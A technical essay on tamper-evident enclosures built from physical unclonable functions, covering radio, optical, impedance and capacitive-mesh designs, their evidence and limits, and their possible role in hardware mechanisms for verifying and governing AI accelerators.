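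A radio fingerprint may recover after an intrusion. The 2.5-millimeter holes in the lid had a negligible effect on how well the case contained the waves, because they are much smaller than the wavelength. If someone drills such a hole in a device that is switched off, reads out a chip with a needle and removes the needle, the response measured at the next power-up may be almost the same as before. An alarm that runs continuously would have detected the needle while it was inside.

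In 2020 Tobisch, Zenger and Paar described an electromagnetic enclosure PUF, in which the case contains material that absorbs or scatters the waves. A scattering material can supply the missing randomness if its pieces lie in random positions, like the particles in the Philips coating. An intruder's drill also has to remove or displace part of the material. Absorbing material can keep the waves away from moving parts such as fans, but it also shortens the echoes and so reduces the number of independent values. Wavelengths of several centimeters may still be too long to reveal a narrow channel through the filling.

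Key derivation and monitoring can work together, as in the Fraunhofer covers. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a set of designs for controls built into AI hardware, estimates that deriving a key from a PUF may take seconds, compared with milliseconds for active sensing. Monitoring in the radio prototypes also takes seconds, so they do not yet have this advantage.

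### Shrinking the case to a package

The smallest enclosure that Staat and colleagues tested was an aluminum box several times as long and wide as an accelerator package and about a hundred times as high as the gap under a typical lid. Radio waves at the same frequencies behave very differently in a space as small as that gap.

A closed metal box carries waves well only at its resonances, the frequencies at which a whole number of half-waves fits between the walls. In a flat, empty box whose height is less than half a wavelength, these are

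f = (c/2) × √((m/a)² + (n/b)²)

where c is the speed of light, a and b are the length and width, and m and n are whole numbers from 1 upward. For a hollow 7 by 7 centimeters wide and 1 millimeter high, the lowest resonance is at 3.0 GHz. Below that, no wave travels between the walls, and the field fades within a short distance of the transmitting antenna.

For a large box, the number of resonances up to a frequency f is about (8π/3) × V × (f/c)³, where V is the volume. This gives the following comparison for empty spaces:

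| Space | Highest frequency | Resonances |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminum box, 60 × 31 × 11 cm | 9 GHz | about 4,600 |
| Hollow, 7 × 7 × 0.1 cm | 9 GHz | 10 |
| Hollow, 7 × 7 × 0.1 cm | 100 GHz | about 1,660 |

Because the hollow is square, its ten resonances up to 9 GHz lie at only six different frequencies. Six peaks make a poor fingerprint, and a needle inserted where these few waves are weak goes unnoticed. A filling with a dielectric constant of 4 would halve the wavelengths and raise the number of resonances to 47, but fillings also absorb some of the energy and blur the peaks together.

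An accelerator package has even less room than this, because dies and memory stacks fill most of the space between the substrate and the metal lid or cold plate. The metal has to touch the backs of the dies through a thin layer of thermal material to carry away their heat. Ordinary silicon also conducts slightly and absorbs part of the wave. The remaining space is a channel around the edge. If the silicon acted as a solid wall, a channel 1 centimeter wide would carry no waves below 15 GHz.

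The height of the gap also limits how far a needle can reach into the field. In the aluminum box, the response changed noticeably only once the needle was about 10 millimeters deep, but a needle through the lid of a package would hit the substrate or a die after 1 millimeter or less. The quarter-wavelength rule probably doesn't apply to such a flat gap, because the electric field runs straight from the substrate to the lid, parallel to a vertical needle. Even so, a conductor one millimeter long has little effect on waves several centimeters long.

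Shorter waves could make up for much of this. If every dimension of a case, including the needle, shrinks tenfold and the frequency rises tenfold, the waves behave the same way, apart from losses in the materials. A package would need frequencies of roughly 20 to 90 GHz to detect a 1-millimeter insertion as well as the laboratory system detected a 10-millimeter one, and the needle would have to be a tenth as thick. Staat and colleagues recommend higher frequencies for future work and note that integrated radio chips above 20 GHz are becoming cheaper because of 5G and radar. They expect terahertz waves might even resolve details smaller than 0.1 millimeters. Neither they nor the 2025 researchers tested this.

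The method requires a closed boundary, which a metal lid could form if it made continuous contact with the substrate's ground layer. A package without a lid has no such boundary, because the cold plate rests on the dies and leaves gaps at the sides. Waves would escape through these gaps, and changes outside the package would affect the response. Replacing the cold plate would also change the reference, so the accelerator would need a new enrollment each time.

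The method suits the server around an accelerator better, since a server case is similar in size and air space to the tested enclosures. It also helps that a new reference can be recorded after an authorized repair. But the evidence at this scale is for metal needles a millimeter thick that reach 40 millimeters into the case, a much larger intrusion than the 0.3-millimeter holes that the Fraunhofer covers detect. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists radio measurement as a possible sensor and notes that researchers have tested it only with metallic probes.

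## Light through a polymer layer and impedance measured from inside a chip

Light has a wavelength of less than a micrometer, so it can reveal much finer damage than the centimeter-long radio waves in a server case. To protect a finished circuit board, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory added LEDs and an image sensor and coated the board with a thin layer of transparent polymer. The layer acts as a waveguide, trapping light and carrying it sideways. Small flaws in the polymer determine the image that reaches the sensor, and this image is the board's fingerprint.

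Vai, Whelihan and colleagues (2016) explain the design in *Secure Embedded Systems* with the example of a small surveillance drone that an adversary is likely to capture. Some military devices are also left unattended for so long that it is hard to keep the sensors of an ordinary protective enclosure powered.

### How flaws in the layer form an image

The patent text *Waveguide With Dielectric Light Reflectors* describes the optics of such a layer. A mirror, cut into the waveguide at an angle, sends the LED's light sideways into a polymer core between layers of a second polymer, the cladding. The core has a refractive index of 1.59 and the cladding 1.49. Light in the core reflects completely at the boundary if its angle from the perpendicular is larger than θ, where

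sin θ = 1.49 / 1.59 = 0.937

This gives an angle of about 70 degrees. Light travelling at a flatter angle stays in the core, and an absorbing layer removes the light that started out in the cladding. The sensor receives light only from the cladding, so with a perfect core almost no light would reach it. In a real core, uneven spots scatter some light into the cladding, and part of it reaches the sensor. A probe that pierces the layers scatters more light, which changes the image.

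An outer silver coating keeps light from escaping, but it reflects only 97 to 98% each time, so at most about two thirds of the light is left after 20 reflections. Applying the silver is also expensive and can damage electronic components. The inventors replace it with a third polymer whose refractive index is 1.40 or less. This layer reflects all light that strikes it at a shallow angle, and they estimate that it brings at least twice as much light to the sensor. More light shortens the exposure, which was impractically long in the glitter-filled resin of Moeskops and colleagues.

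### From an image to a key

Temperature changes the image even if nobody touches the board. The device needs a way to ignore this change and still react to a probe. Spain, Fuller and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Keys from Physical Unclonable Functions*, trained software to find the parts of the image that best separate the two. They looked for weighted sums of pixels for which this ratio is as large as possible:

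R = (average squared distance of damaged images from the intact mean) / (average squared distance of intact images from the intact mean)

The usual method, linear discriminant analysis, compares the averages of the two groups instead. This works badly for detecting tampering because different attacks can push a value in opposite directions. The table shows a made-up case with two parts of an image and four attacks.

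| Part of the image | Typical change with temperature | Change after each attack | Average change after attack | Ratio R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 10 | +12, +12, +12, +12 | +12 | 144 / 100 = 1.44 |
| Right | 1 | +8, −8, +8, −8 | 0 | 64 / 1 = 64 |

The right part is much better evidence of tampering. The usual method would discard it because its average change is zero, but the new ratio selects it.

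In the prototype, the software reduces each image to 81,920 pixels, picks 2,500 values from it at random and combines them into 60 weighted sums. These 60 values go into a fuzzy extractor, a general scheme for getting a stable key from noisy values and helper data. The software can't just classify the image as intact or damaged, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't contain enough randomness for a key. Even 60 values are not many for a 128-bit key, which needs more than two secret bits from each on average, before any loss to helper data.

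Choosing 2,500 values at random may also miss some damage. If the values are plain pixels, the software uses about 3% of the image, and damage that alters 30 pixels would affect only about one selected pixel on average. Spain and colleagues also tried frequency components of the image as input. Each component depends on the whole image, so a small hole changes all of them a little.

Moeskops and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects of damage and temperature in their glitter images. Drilling caused a strong change in one place and in all three color channels, while temperature caused scattered noise, mostly in a single channel. Their key generator keeps only the most stable 20% of the image and divides it into about 539,000 segments of three pixels. It combines each segment with a random value and hashes all the results into the key, so a single wrong segment changes the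 key completely. The design is therefore very sensitive to damage but also to noise. For key generation to fail less than once in a million attempts, each segment could fail at most about twice in a trillion readings, if the failures are independent. With one of their settings, Moeskops and colleagues lost a few segments when the temperature changed.

### Pressing a probe into the waveguide

Spain and colleagues made five boards, each with three LEDs and one sensor. They treated each LED as a separate PUF, which gave them 13 valid PUFs. The temperature cycled between −10 °C and 50 °C over three hours while they took 10,000 images per LED. They then pressed a tungsten probe into the coating of seven of the PUFs, withdrew it immediately, and took another 10,000 images of each over the same temperature range.

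The measure of success was the share of intact images that were closer to the reference image than any damaged image was. Without the trained software, this share averaged about 50% and varied widely between PUFs. The software raised it to nearly 100%, in one case from 30% to 100%. The results depended on where the probe went in, which LED was on and how the software described the image. Pixel values and the strengths of the image's frequency components worked well, but the phases of those components did not.

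The probe was no longer in the coating when the researchers took the second set of images, so the damage it left was enough to reveal the tampering. This matters for a device that is switched off during the attack, because it can only check for tampering afterwards. A radio measurement of a case, by contrast, may return to normal once the needle is out.

The evidence for the near-perfect detection rate is weak, however. The researchers trained and tested the software on different images of the same seven damaged PUFs. Spain and colleagues write that a thorough test would use different PUFs and that they had too few to measure how unpredictable the fingerprints are. Only two of the PUFs were made by the same process, so some of the differences between boards probably came from how the team had built them. For the same reason, the researchers left out the part of their method that keeps the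 fingerprints of different boards apart.

They tried one kind of attack and do not give the probe's diameter. They report only distances between images, so it is unknown how often a device would have recovered its key, or how much of the key an attacker could work out from a damaged image. The Fraunhofer researchers had to answer the second question for their covers, and it proved harder than the first.

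Spain and colleagues suggest that a software update could account for a new attack after the devices are in use. But new weights would give different values for the same image, so each device would need to be enrolled again while it is still intact.

### Starting a computer with the waveguide key

Vai and colleagues connected the waveguide to a security coprocessor, a separate chip that handles keys and encryption. When the power comes on, the coprocessor keeps the main processor halted while it reads the image and derives the key. It then decrypts the start-up software with the key and lets the main processor run it. The operating system and applications follow the same way, so a computer with a damaged coating does not start.

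The main processor can be an ordinary commercial one. Developers can also write and test their software on an uncoated board, apply the polymer just before deployment and then encrypt the software with the key. A Philips-style coating doesn't allow this, because the sensors have to be in the chip from the start.

Immler and colleagues object that the waveguide covers only the top of the board, leaving its edges and underside open. A board has solder joints and tracks on both sides, so an attacker could reach many signals without touching the polymer. The sides of the polymer layer itself are also exposed. *Phosphor-Loaded Waveguide*, a later patent text, adds a luminescent material along the outer edge of the layers. The material glows when light from inside strikes it, so more light comes from more directions and a probe in the layer is more likely to block some of it. The underside of the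 board remains unprotected.

Immler and colleagues also describe uneven light distribution and vibration that can shift the material relative to the sensor as typical problems of optical systems of this kind. Laser-based optical PUFs need precise control of alignment, tilt and temperature, according to *Robust optical physical unclonable function using disordered photonic integrated circuits*. The waveguide should be less sensitive, because its polymer layer is attached to the board and LED light does not produce the fine interference patterns of a laser. But the published tests varied only the temperature, so they did not measure the effect of vibration.

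The Lincoln Laboratory group acknowledged some of these problems in *Optical physical unclonable function* (Vai, Gettings and Geis, 2017), which lists physical stress, temperature, heat dissipation and aging as factors that affect the fingerprint. The paper reports work on the waveguide's construction and longevity and on cooling the board, as well as a better ability to tell intact systems from disturbed ones. Cooling is particularly difficult in this design because the polymer lies between the chips and the air.

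The running device is another weak point, because Immler and colleagues found no mechanism in the architecture that monitors the coating after start-up. Vai and colleagues write that the coprocessor can confirm the board's identity during and after start-up, but they don't describe a coating alarm, which would also need to erase the keys quickly.

*A New Security Architecture for Smartcards Utilizing PUF's* (Esbach, Fumy and colleagues, 2012) proposes a related design for smart cards, because a PUF in the silicon protects the chip but not the card around it. Immler and colleagues describe the design as an optical "backscatter" PUF that is similar in purpose to the Philips coating and, like it, does not protect a running device.

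### A chip that measures its own power supply

Another method needs no cover, because it uses the wiring that supplies the chip with power. This power delivery network runs from the voltage regulator through the circuit board's copper planes and capacitors, then through the package to the transistors. Its impedance is the change in voltage divided by the change in current that causes it. If a chip draws one more ampere and its supply voltage drops by 5 millivolts, the impedance is 5 milliohms.

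A chip can measure the impedance of its own power supply network by switching a block of its circuits on and off at a chosen frequency and recording how much the supply voltage moves. Repeating this at many frequencies gives a curve, and different parts of the curve correspond to different parts of the hardware. The regulator can supply slow changes in current, but the path across the board is too inductive for fast ones, so that current has to come from capacitance close to the transistors. According to *ChipletQuake* (2025), the regulator and board components dominate the impedance at low frequencies, and structures on the chip and the interposer (a layer of fine wiring that connects several dies in one package) dominate at very high frequencies.

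How visible a change is depends on its size. In a simplified model, the capacitance C on the die and the inductance L of the package produce a peak in the curve at

f = 1 / (2π√(LC))

With a capacitance of 100 nanofarads and an inductance of 10 picohenries, the peak is at 159 MHz. A modification that adds one nanofarad lowers it by about 0.8 MHz. A probing needle on the power line that adds one picofarad lowers it by only about 800 Hz, or one part in 200,000. Changes in temperature and load would easily mask a shift that small.

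Researchers have mostly used this kind of measurement to look for altered or counterfeit hardware. *PDNPulse* (2022) uses the power delivery network to find anomalies in circuit boards. *Counterfeit Chip Detection using Scattering Parameter Analysis* (2023) applies the idea to chips, because any change to the die should also affect the network's impedance. *ChipletQuake* applies it to packages that contain several dies. Changes to the logic gates, or to their placement and wiring, can alter the capacitance on the chip by an amount that depends on the size, location and nature of the change.

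These methods compare a measurement with a reference and do not produce a key. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Authenticating a printed circuit board* (2020) describes a sensor connected to a track or component of the board, which is also used only to check that the board is genuine and free of tampering. Deriving a key would be difficult, as it would be with a radio measurement of a server, because boards of one model give nearly the same curve. The curve is also smooth with few peaks, so it contains few independent values.

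A comparison can still reveal an attack made while the device was off, if the attack left a lasting change such as a soldered wire or a missing capacitor. But it gives only a yes or no, which an attacker might forge, and it does not keep encrypted data locked.

Many intrusions that touch no conductor would probably go unnoticed. Metal near the package can shift the impedance slightly even without contact, because the changing supply current induces currents in it. A plastic tool, a hole in the packaging material or a beam of light aimed at the back of the die would leave the impedance curve almost unchanged. A needle on a data line would have only an indirect effect, because the line is outside the power network. Any change a needle does cause disappears once the attacker removes it.

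The chip can catch such an attack only if it is running and measuring continuously. In a thesis on the glitter-filled resin, Moeskops (2024) discusses a system by Tahoura Mosavirik and colleagues that continuously monitors the power network of an entire board. Moeskops points out that such a system must erase its secrets faster than the attacker can read them. Cutting the power to the memory is not enough, because the contents of DRAM, the usual main memory, can take up to five minutes to fade at room temperature and longer below freezing.

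## What proposals for governing AI chips ask of a fingerprinted enclosure

Most of the enclosures described so far protect a device for its owner, but proposals to put PUF enclosures on AI accelerators often have to guard against the owner, who may want to open the package. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes four functions that a government or a treaty partner might want in a chip. The chip could report how much computation a training run used, prove which other chips it is connected to, prove which country it is in, or stop working when its license runs out. An owner who could copy the chip's secret key or reset its counters could defeat all four.

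Software alone could support some of these functions, but Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that cryptographic proofs still require far too much computation for AI workloads, and that there are many easy ways to undermine checks that don't rely on protected hardware.

### Signing and decrypting

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes adding a small "guarantee processor" and a secure enclosure to an accelerator. The processor checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the number of linked chips, and the enclosure keeps the owner from tampering with it. One option for the enclosure is a PUF, such as a conductive mesh in the wall.

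The device could use the PUF key to sign attestations, which are statements about its state and recent work. In a simple version, a verifier sends a fresh random number, the device signs it together with its statement, and the verifier checks the signature against a public key recorded at enrollment. If someone has opened the enclosure, the key is wrong and the signature check fails. But the compute dies still work, so the owner can keep using the accelerator for anything that needs no signature.

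To prevent that, Petrie and Aarne suggest using the key to encrypt something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it) or the tuned coefficients of its circuits. But accelerators of one model normally run the same firmware, so a single unencrypted copy, perhaps leaked by a manufacturer's employee, would unlock all of them. If the coefficients differ from chip to chip, one leaked set would not unlock the others, but an attacker with the manufacturer's tuning procedure could work out each chip's coefficients.

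A PUF protects information, but a limit on how someone uses a chip depends on a function. O'Gara and colleagues note that deleting information is easier than destroying a function. They suggest building part of the chip from reconfigurable circuits, so that the chip can delete the circuits' configuration if it detects tampering. If all chips shared the same configuration, it would have the same weakness as shared firmware.

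The key is also exposed while the device uses it, because an attacker could read it from the chip's wires and registers with microprobes or with a laser that senses voltages inside the chip. PUFs that can produce many different keys don't solve this problem, because the device needs the same key each time to decrypt the same stored data. Petrie and Aarne propose arranging the enclosure so that nobody can reach those wires and registers without destroying the PUF. The Philips coating would not meet this condition because it left the back of the chip open.

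### Four uses, four attackers

Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure needs only tamper evidence if its purpose is to verify how an accelerator has been used. Guarantees about future use require a tamper response that permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can bypass the rules. Their threat models cover four situations:

| Use | Attacker | Likely scale | Needed from the enclosure |
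|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | A company that fears discovery | A few trusted employees and a few chips | Tamper evidence |
| Verifying a treaty | A state that fears discovery | Possibly hundreds of specialists | Tamper evidence that survives expert repair |
| Enforcing a treaty | A state that breaks it openly | Possibly thousands of experts and very many chips | Permanent disablement |
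| Protecting model weights | An outside thief or a rogue employee | A single chip may be enough | Erasure before anyone can read the weights |

The company in the first row may involve more people than expected. Petrie and Aarne cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, which involved dozens of employees. The state in the second row may also help design the enclosure, and could make it vulnerable to one particular laser attack.

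An attacker who fears discovery has to worry about inspections. If a state has opened a fraction p of its accelerators and inspectors examine n of them at random, the chance that they examine at least one opened accelerator is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a state has opened 1% of its AI chips, inspecting 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one opened chip. If it has opened one in 10,000, the chance is only 3%. A PUF improves on this because the verifier can request a signature from every chip. But an attacker who has extracted the key can produce valid signatures, and then only a physical inspection might reveal the hole. The owner could also report opened chips as lost, so the verifier has to investigate every chip that stops responding.

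Enforcement requires more than the loss of a key. Petrie and Aarne consider three ways to destroy an accelerator: a capacitor that sends excessive voltage through the chip, antifuses (tiny links that permanently connect under high voltage), and a layer of nanothermite that burns the die. All three need stored energy at the moment of intrusion. If the device checked its fingerprint only at the next power-up, an attacker could first cut the wires to the destructive part. A PUF therefore removes the need for a battery only where losing the key is enough.

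O'Gara and colleagues recommend exploring PUFs to avoid the complication of batteries, and describe an enclosure that works like the Fraunhofer covers. One of the ten authors, Vincent Immler, was first author of the 2018 and 2019 Fraunhofer papers, and the passage cites his 2018 work. James Petrie is an author of both 2025 proposals, and the one he wrote with Aarne cites a survey of enclosures that Immler co-wrote. The agreement between the two proposals is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips.

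### Chip, board or rack

The enclosure could surround one chip, one accelerator board, a tray with several accelerators, or a whole rack. Petrie and Aarne think that larger enclosures would be faster to design because they need less adaptation to each accelerator. But an attacker who opens a rack gains access to many accelerators at once, and the operator can't open a sealed rack for repairs. When Meta trained a model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators, the training was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected interruptions. A sealed rack would therefore need spare accelerators inside. Using spares is easier when all the accelerators connect through central switches than when they connect in a grid, where one failure complicates the routing.

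A small enclosure leaves more wires outside, and the device has to encrypt the data on them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges about 3 × 10¹² bytes per second with its memory and can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so encrypting all memory traffic would take

(3 × 10¹² × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 11%

of its computing power. Traffic over the fast links between neighboring accelerators would take about 3%. An enclosure around the package, which also contains the memory stacks, avoids the larger cost.

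### Cost and the vendor's cooperation

Petrie and Aarne guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1 to 2% in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. For a hypothetical $30,000 accelerator, a 1 to 2% increase is $300 to $600, which would have to cover the enclosure, its electronics and everything else in the scheme.

False alarms are another drawback. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a small rate per chip could disrupt a cluster of thousands. If reconstruction fails once in a million attempts, the usual design target, a cluster of 100,000 accelerators would have about one failure every ten restarts. A second attempt would usually succeed if the cause was random noise, but a design that shuts down permanently after one failure, like the Philips chip, would leave the accelerator unusable.

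Another company could add an enclosure and a processor that signs reports without the chip manufacturer's help, but it could not easily make the accelerator depend on the PUF key, because many chips accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. Building the parts into new accelerators would take one to four years of design work, by Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate, and the new generation would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to replace the old one at the frontier. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI are also developing chips, so one enclosure design may not fit them all.

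O'Gara and colleagues suggest that manufacturers have a commercial motive, because governments that could see how buyers use the chips might restrict exports less, giving manufacturers more customers. O'Gara and colleagues also say that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing controls, and would probably want other safeguards.

Petrie and Aarne's near-term plan does not depend on a PUF. They estimate that adapting existing methods into a tamper-evident enclosure, for use within one to three years, would take two to ten person-years. They mention seals, locks and cameras, and call for as little unproven technology as possible. By that standard, a PUF enclosure would come later, because no such product is known to be on sale.

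### A state that owns the chips

Petrie and Aarne write that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. That cost matters because it affects how quickly a state could convert many accelerators. If one technician needed ten working days to open an enclosure and bypass the controls inside, 2,000 technicians could convert 10,000 accelerators in 50 working days. The enclosures would then only delay a state that no longer cares about discovery. A state that wants a copy of the model weights would need to defeat only one enclosure.

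Petrie and Aarne argue that the system doesn't have to be perfect, only hard enough to defeat that it deters most violations. They compare it to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose verification was also imperfect. O'Gara and colleagues note that accelerators last only about three years, which limits how long an attack on one generation remains useful. Both arguments are stronger if states want to appear to comply with the treaty than if they might openly abandon it.

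Owners also have reason to distrust the sealed part of the chip, which could spy on them or sabotage their work. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which contained a backdoor for US government agencies and never came into wide use, partly because of privacy concerns. The proposed remedy is to make the design open so that outsiders can compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. But opening a finished PUF enclosure destroys its fingerprint, so inspectors must either take their samples before the manufacturer closes the enclosures or lose the accelerators they open.

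### Prototypes, funding and alternatives

The company TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruitment post on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h claims that the enclosures prevent nanometer-scale modifications. Its engineers' work includes sensor layers and conductive traces, which would fit either a battery-backed mesh or a PUF.

MITRE's US patent *Delay-based Physical Unclonable Functions for Chiplet Interconnects* (June 2026) describes a fingerprint inside the package. One die triggers another to send a signal over the interposer, and the signal's characteristics serve as a signature. This could reveal a substituted die, which a cover can't detect if the substitution happens before enrollment. It probably wouldn't detect a probe that doesn't disturb the measured wires.

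Public money is also available for related research. ARIA, the British research agency that commissioned Petrie and Aarne's study, published its first *Scaling Trust* call for proposals in February 2026. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which sets out the research area behind the call, lists PUFs among the possible building blocks but notes that the link between the digital and the physical is hard to secure. Another funding announcement, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, says that such mechanisms have "meaningful limitations" in verifying how people use AI hardware.

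Some researchers would verify the data center instead of each chip. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose devices that record hashes (short codes computed from the data) of all traffic entering or leaving the building. The verifier can later ask the operator to produce the data behind any hash. Both sides monitor the hashes through passive optical splitters, so neither has to trust a processor made by the other. They chose this approach partly because an earlier survey concluded that no single technique for checking chips is sufficient against a highly capable adversary. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

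The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) requires physical monitoring of the building and network taps that intercept all or almost all communication. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes an earlier layer of this plan, which relies on guards, access controls and inspections of the wiring and avoids deep inspection of the silicon. Where both sides accept guards, a PUF enclosure adds a second safeguard. It matters more during shipping, storage and resale, when the chips are outside the guarded building.

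### Requirements for an enclosure

Leaving aside whether a cover on an accelerator package can meet them, the proposals imply these requirements:

- The enclosure surrounds the compute dies, the memory, the guarantee processor and the circuit that derives the key, on every side that a probe or laser could reach. The device encrypts sensitive data that leaves the enclosure.
- It resists an attacker with laboratory equipment, spare accelerators to practice on and about three years to work. For treaty verification, this may be a secret team of hundreds.
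- A verifier other than the owner checks signatures against an enrollment that both sides trust, and inspectors examine some of the enclosures in person.
- The device derives its key at every power-up and monitors the enclosure while it runs, with a response faster than an attacker can copy the key. The verifier requests signatures on a fixed schedule and investigates any chip that stays silent.
- When a check fails, the device withholds its signature and erases its secrets, and the verifier treats it as compromised until an inspector has examined it. If the purpose is to enforce limits on future use, the accelerator must also become permanently unusable.

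## Covering an accelerator package the size of a palm

No published prototype covers an AI accelerator package, so the figures below are estimates scaled from the 2019 Fraunhofer cover and the Philips coating to the size and power of such a package.

### Size and power of current packages

TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's AI chips, gives the size of a package's interposer in reticles. One reticle, about 850 square millimeters, is the largest area a lithography machine can expose in one step.

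TSMC has mass-produced interposers with an area of 3.5 reticles since 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*, it has now begun mass production at 5.5 reticles, with up to 12 memory stacks. AnandTech's *TSMC Readies 8x Reticle Super Carrier Interposer For Next-Gen Chips* lists the 5.5-reticle interposer at 4,719 square millimeters, on a substrate of 100 by 100 millimeters, about the size of an adult's palm. TSMC plans an interposer of 9.5 reticles on a substrate of 120 by 150 millimeters for 2027, and one of 14 reticles with 20 memory stacks for 2028.

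Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has two compute dies of about 800 square millimeters each, according to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026). Rubin Ultra, due in the second half of 2027, has four. Its package also holds a terabyte of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. The outer dimensions of these packages are harder to find. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reveals Vera Rubin Superchip for the first time* offers only a comparison, reporting that Rubin's metal heat spreader is about the same size as that of its predecessor, Blackwell.

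Power figures are also uncertain. An unsigned blog post, *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Platform Deep Dive*, gives an unconfirmed figure of about 1,800 watts for Rubin. The estimates here assume a package of 100 by 100 millimeters with 1,600 square millimeters of compute dies and a round 1,000 watts. If the blog post is right, the package produces almost twice as much heat as assumed here.

### How many sensor nodes fit

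A sheet of 100 by 100 millimeters has 51% of the area of the 2019 cover, so it would hold about 65 differential nodes of the same size instead of 128. If the mesh has eight transmitting pairs and eight receiving electrodes, a 0.3-millimeter hole that cuts one electrode in each layer destroys at least 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 nodes. At 3.46 bits per node, the hole destroys about 52 bits of min-entropy, compared with 80 on the 2019 cover. An attacker who managed to read all the other nodes could find the missing 52 bits by computer search, so 65 nodes are too few.

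Maringer and Hiller's calculations for 128-bit security gave a minimum of 459 cells and showed that about 1,400 are enough. To fit that many on the sheet, each node must contain fewer crossings. With tracks and gaps of 100 micrometers, a crossing occupies 0.2 by 0.2 millimeters, so the sheet has room for at most 250,000. Each differential node needs two ordinary nodes, which leaves

250,000 / (2 × 459) ≈ 270 crossings per node, or 250,000 / (2 × 1,400) ≈ 90

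instead of the 1,800 on the 2019 cover.

Smaller nodes differ less from one another. Immler and colleagues assume that a node's crossings vary independently, so its standard deviation grows with the square root of their number. For 270 crossings it is

29.6 × √(270 / 1,800) ≈ 11.5 femtofarads

With the narrow intervals possible at room temperature, the entropy formula for the 2019 cover then gives log₂(4.13 × 11.5 / 3.4), or about 3.8 bits. With the 6.6-femtofarad intervals that allow for temperature drift, it gives 2.8 bits. The table repeats the calculation for 90 crossings and for the larger substrate planned for 2027.

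| Sheet | Differential nodes | Crossings per node | Standard deviation (fF) | Bits per node, room temperature | Bits per node, with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 cover, 140 × 140 mm | 128 | 1,800 | 29.6 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| 100 × 100 mm | 459 | 270 | 11.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 × 100 mm | 1,400 | 90 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 120 × 150 mm | 459 | 490 | 15.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| 120 × 150 mm | 1,400 | 160 | 8.8 | 3.4 | 2.5 |

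These numbers are based on the assumption that noise and temperature drift stay the same in femtofarads when the nodes shrink, which is probably too pessimistic. A smaller node has less capacitance to drift. In a mesh with more electrodes on a smaller sheet, each electrode is also shorter, so it has less capacitance to the shields, which usually lowers an amplifier's noise.

But the square-root rule may be too optimistic, because it holds only if the crossings vary independently. Some of the difference between neighboring nodes may come from gradual changes in copper thickness across the sheet, and that part would shrink in direct proportion to the number of crossings. If all of the difference shrank this way, a node with 270 crossings would give only 2.4 bits at room temperature and 1.5 with drift. Immler and colleagues measured covers with only one node size, which isn't enough to determine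 how the difference scales.

The bits in the table are also averages over intervals of equal width, whereas the figure of 1,400 cells assumes four intervals of equal probability. With 90 crossings, the two middle intervals would be about 4.4 femtofarads wide. The 2019 cover needed 6.6 to allow for drift, so the device would often misread values near the middle. With 459 nodes and eight intervals, the middle ones would be narrower, at 3.7 femtofarads. A mesh of this kind would therefore need much better temperature compensation than the 2019 cover had.

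One advantage of small nodes is that holes are easier to detect. A 0.3-millimeter hole removes nearly two crossings, or about 48 femtofarads, from the node beneath it, whatever the node's size. On the 2019 cover this is 1.6 standard deviations, so the reading would still look ordinary. On a node with 90 crossings it is about seven standard deviations, so the device could reject the reading as impossible even if an attacker had repaired the cut tracks.

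Measuring more nodes takes longer. The 2019 circuit needs 0.3 milliseconds per differential node, so a single pass over 1,400 nodes would take 0.42 seconds, a long gap for an alarm that has to respond before someone copies a key. The ten passes at start-up would take 4.2 seconds. Immler and colleagues estimate that a circuit that reads all receiving electrodes at once could measure their 8 transmitting pairs in 4.8 milliseconds. At that rate, 40 pairs would take 24 milliseconds. This would require a dedicated chip, but a package would have no room for the separate amplifiers of the 2019 design anyway.

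### Why the tracks must be finer

With eight intervals, a hole must also destroy at least 83 to 85 cells, so adding nodes is not enough. If the hole cuts one electrode in each layer, the smallest mesh that meets this condition has about 42 pairs and 43 receiving electrodes, or 1,806 differential nodes. On a palm-sized sheet, each node would then have only 69 crossings and give less than two bits after the allowance for drift, but the calculation needs three. The design therefore doesn't work on a package of this size with 100-micrometer tracks.

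Finer tracks would let the same hole cut several electrodes. With tracks and gaps of 25 micrometers, a 0.3-millimeter hole cuts at least five neighboring tracks in each layer. If these belong to five different electrodes, a mesh of 40 pairs and 35 receiving electrodes loses at least three pairs and five receiving electrodes:

3 × 35 + 5 × 40 − 3 × 5 = 290 of 1,400 nodes, or 21%

This would require a new layout, because neighboring tracks on the 2019 cover alternate between only two electrodes. Even a 5-millimeter hole cut only four electrodes when it was placed to do as little damage as possible.

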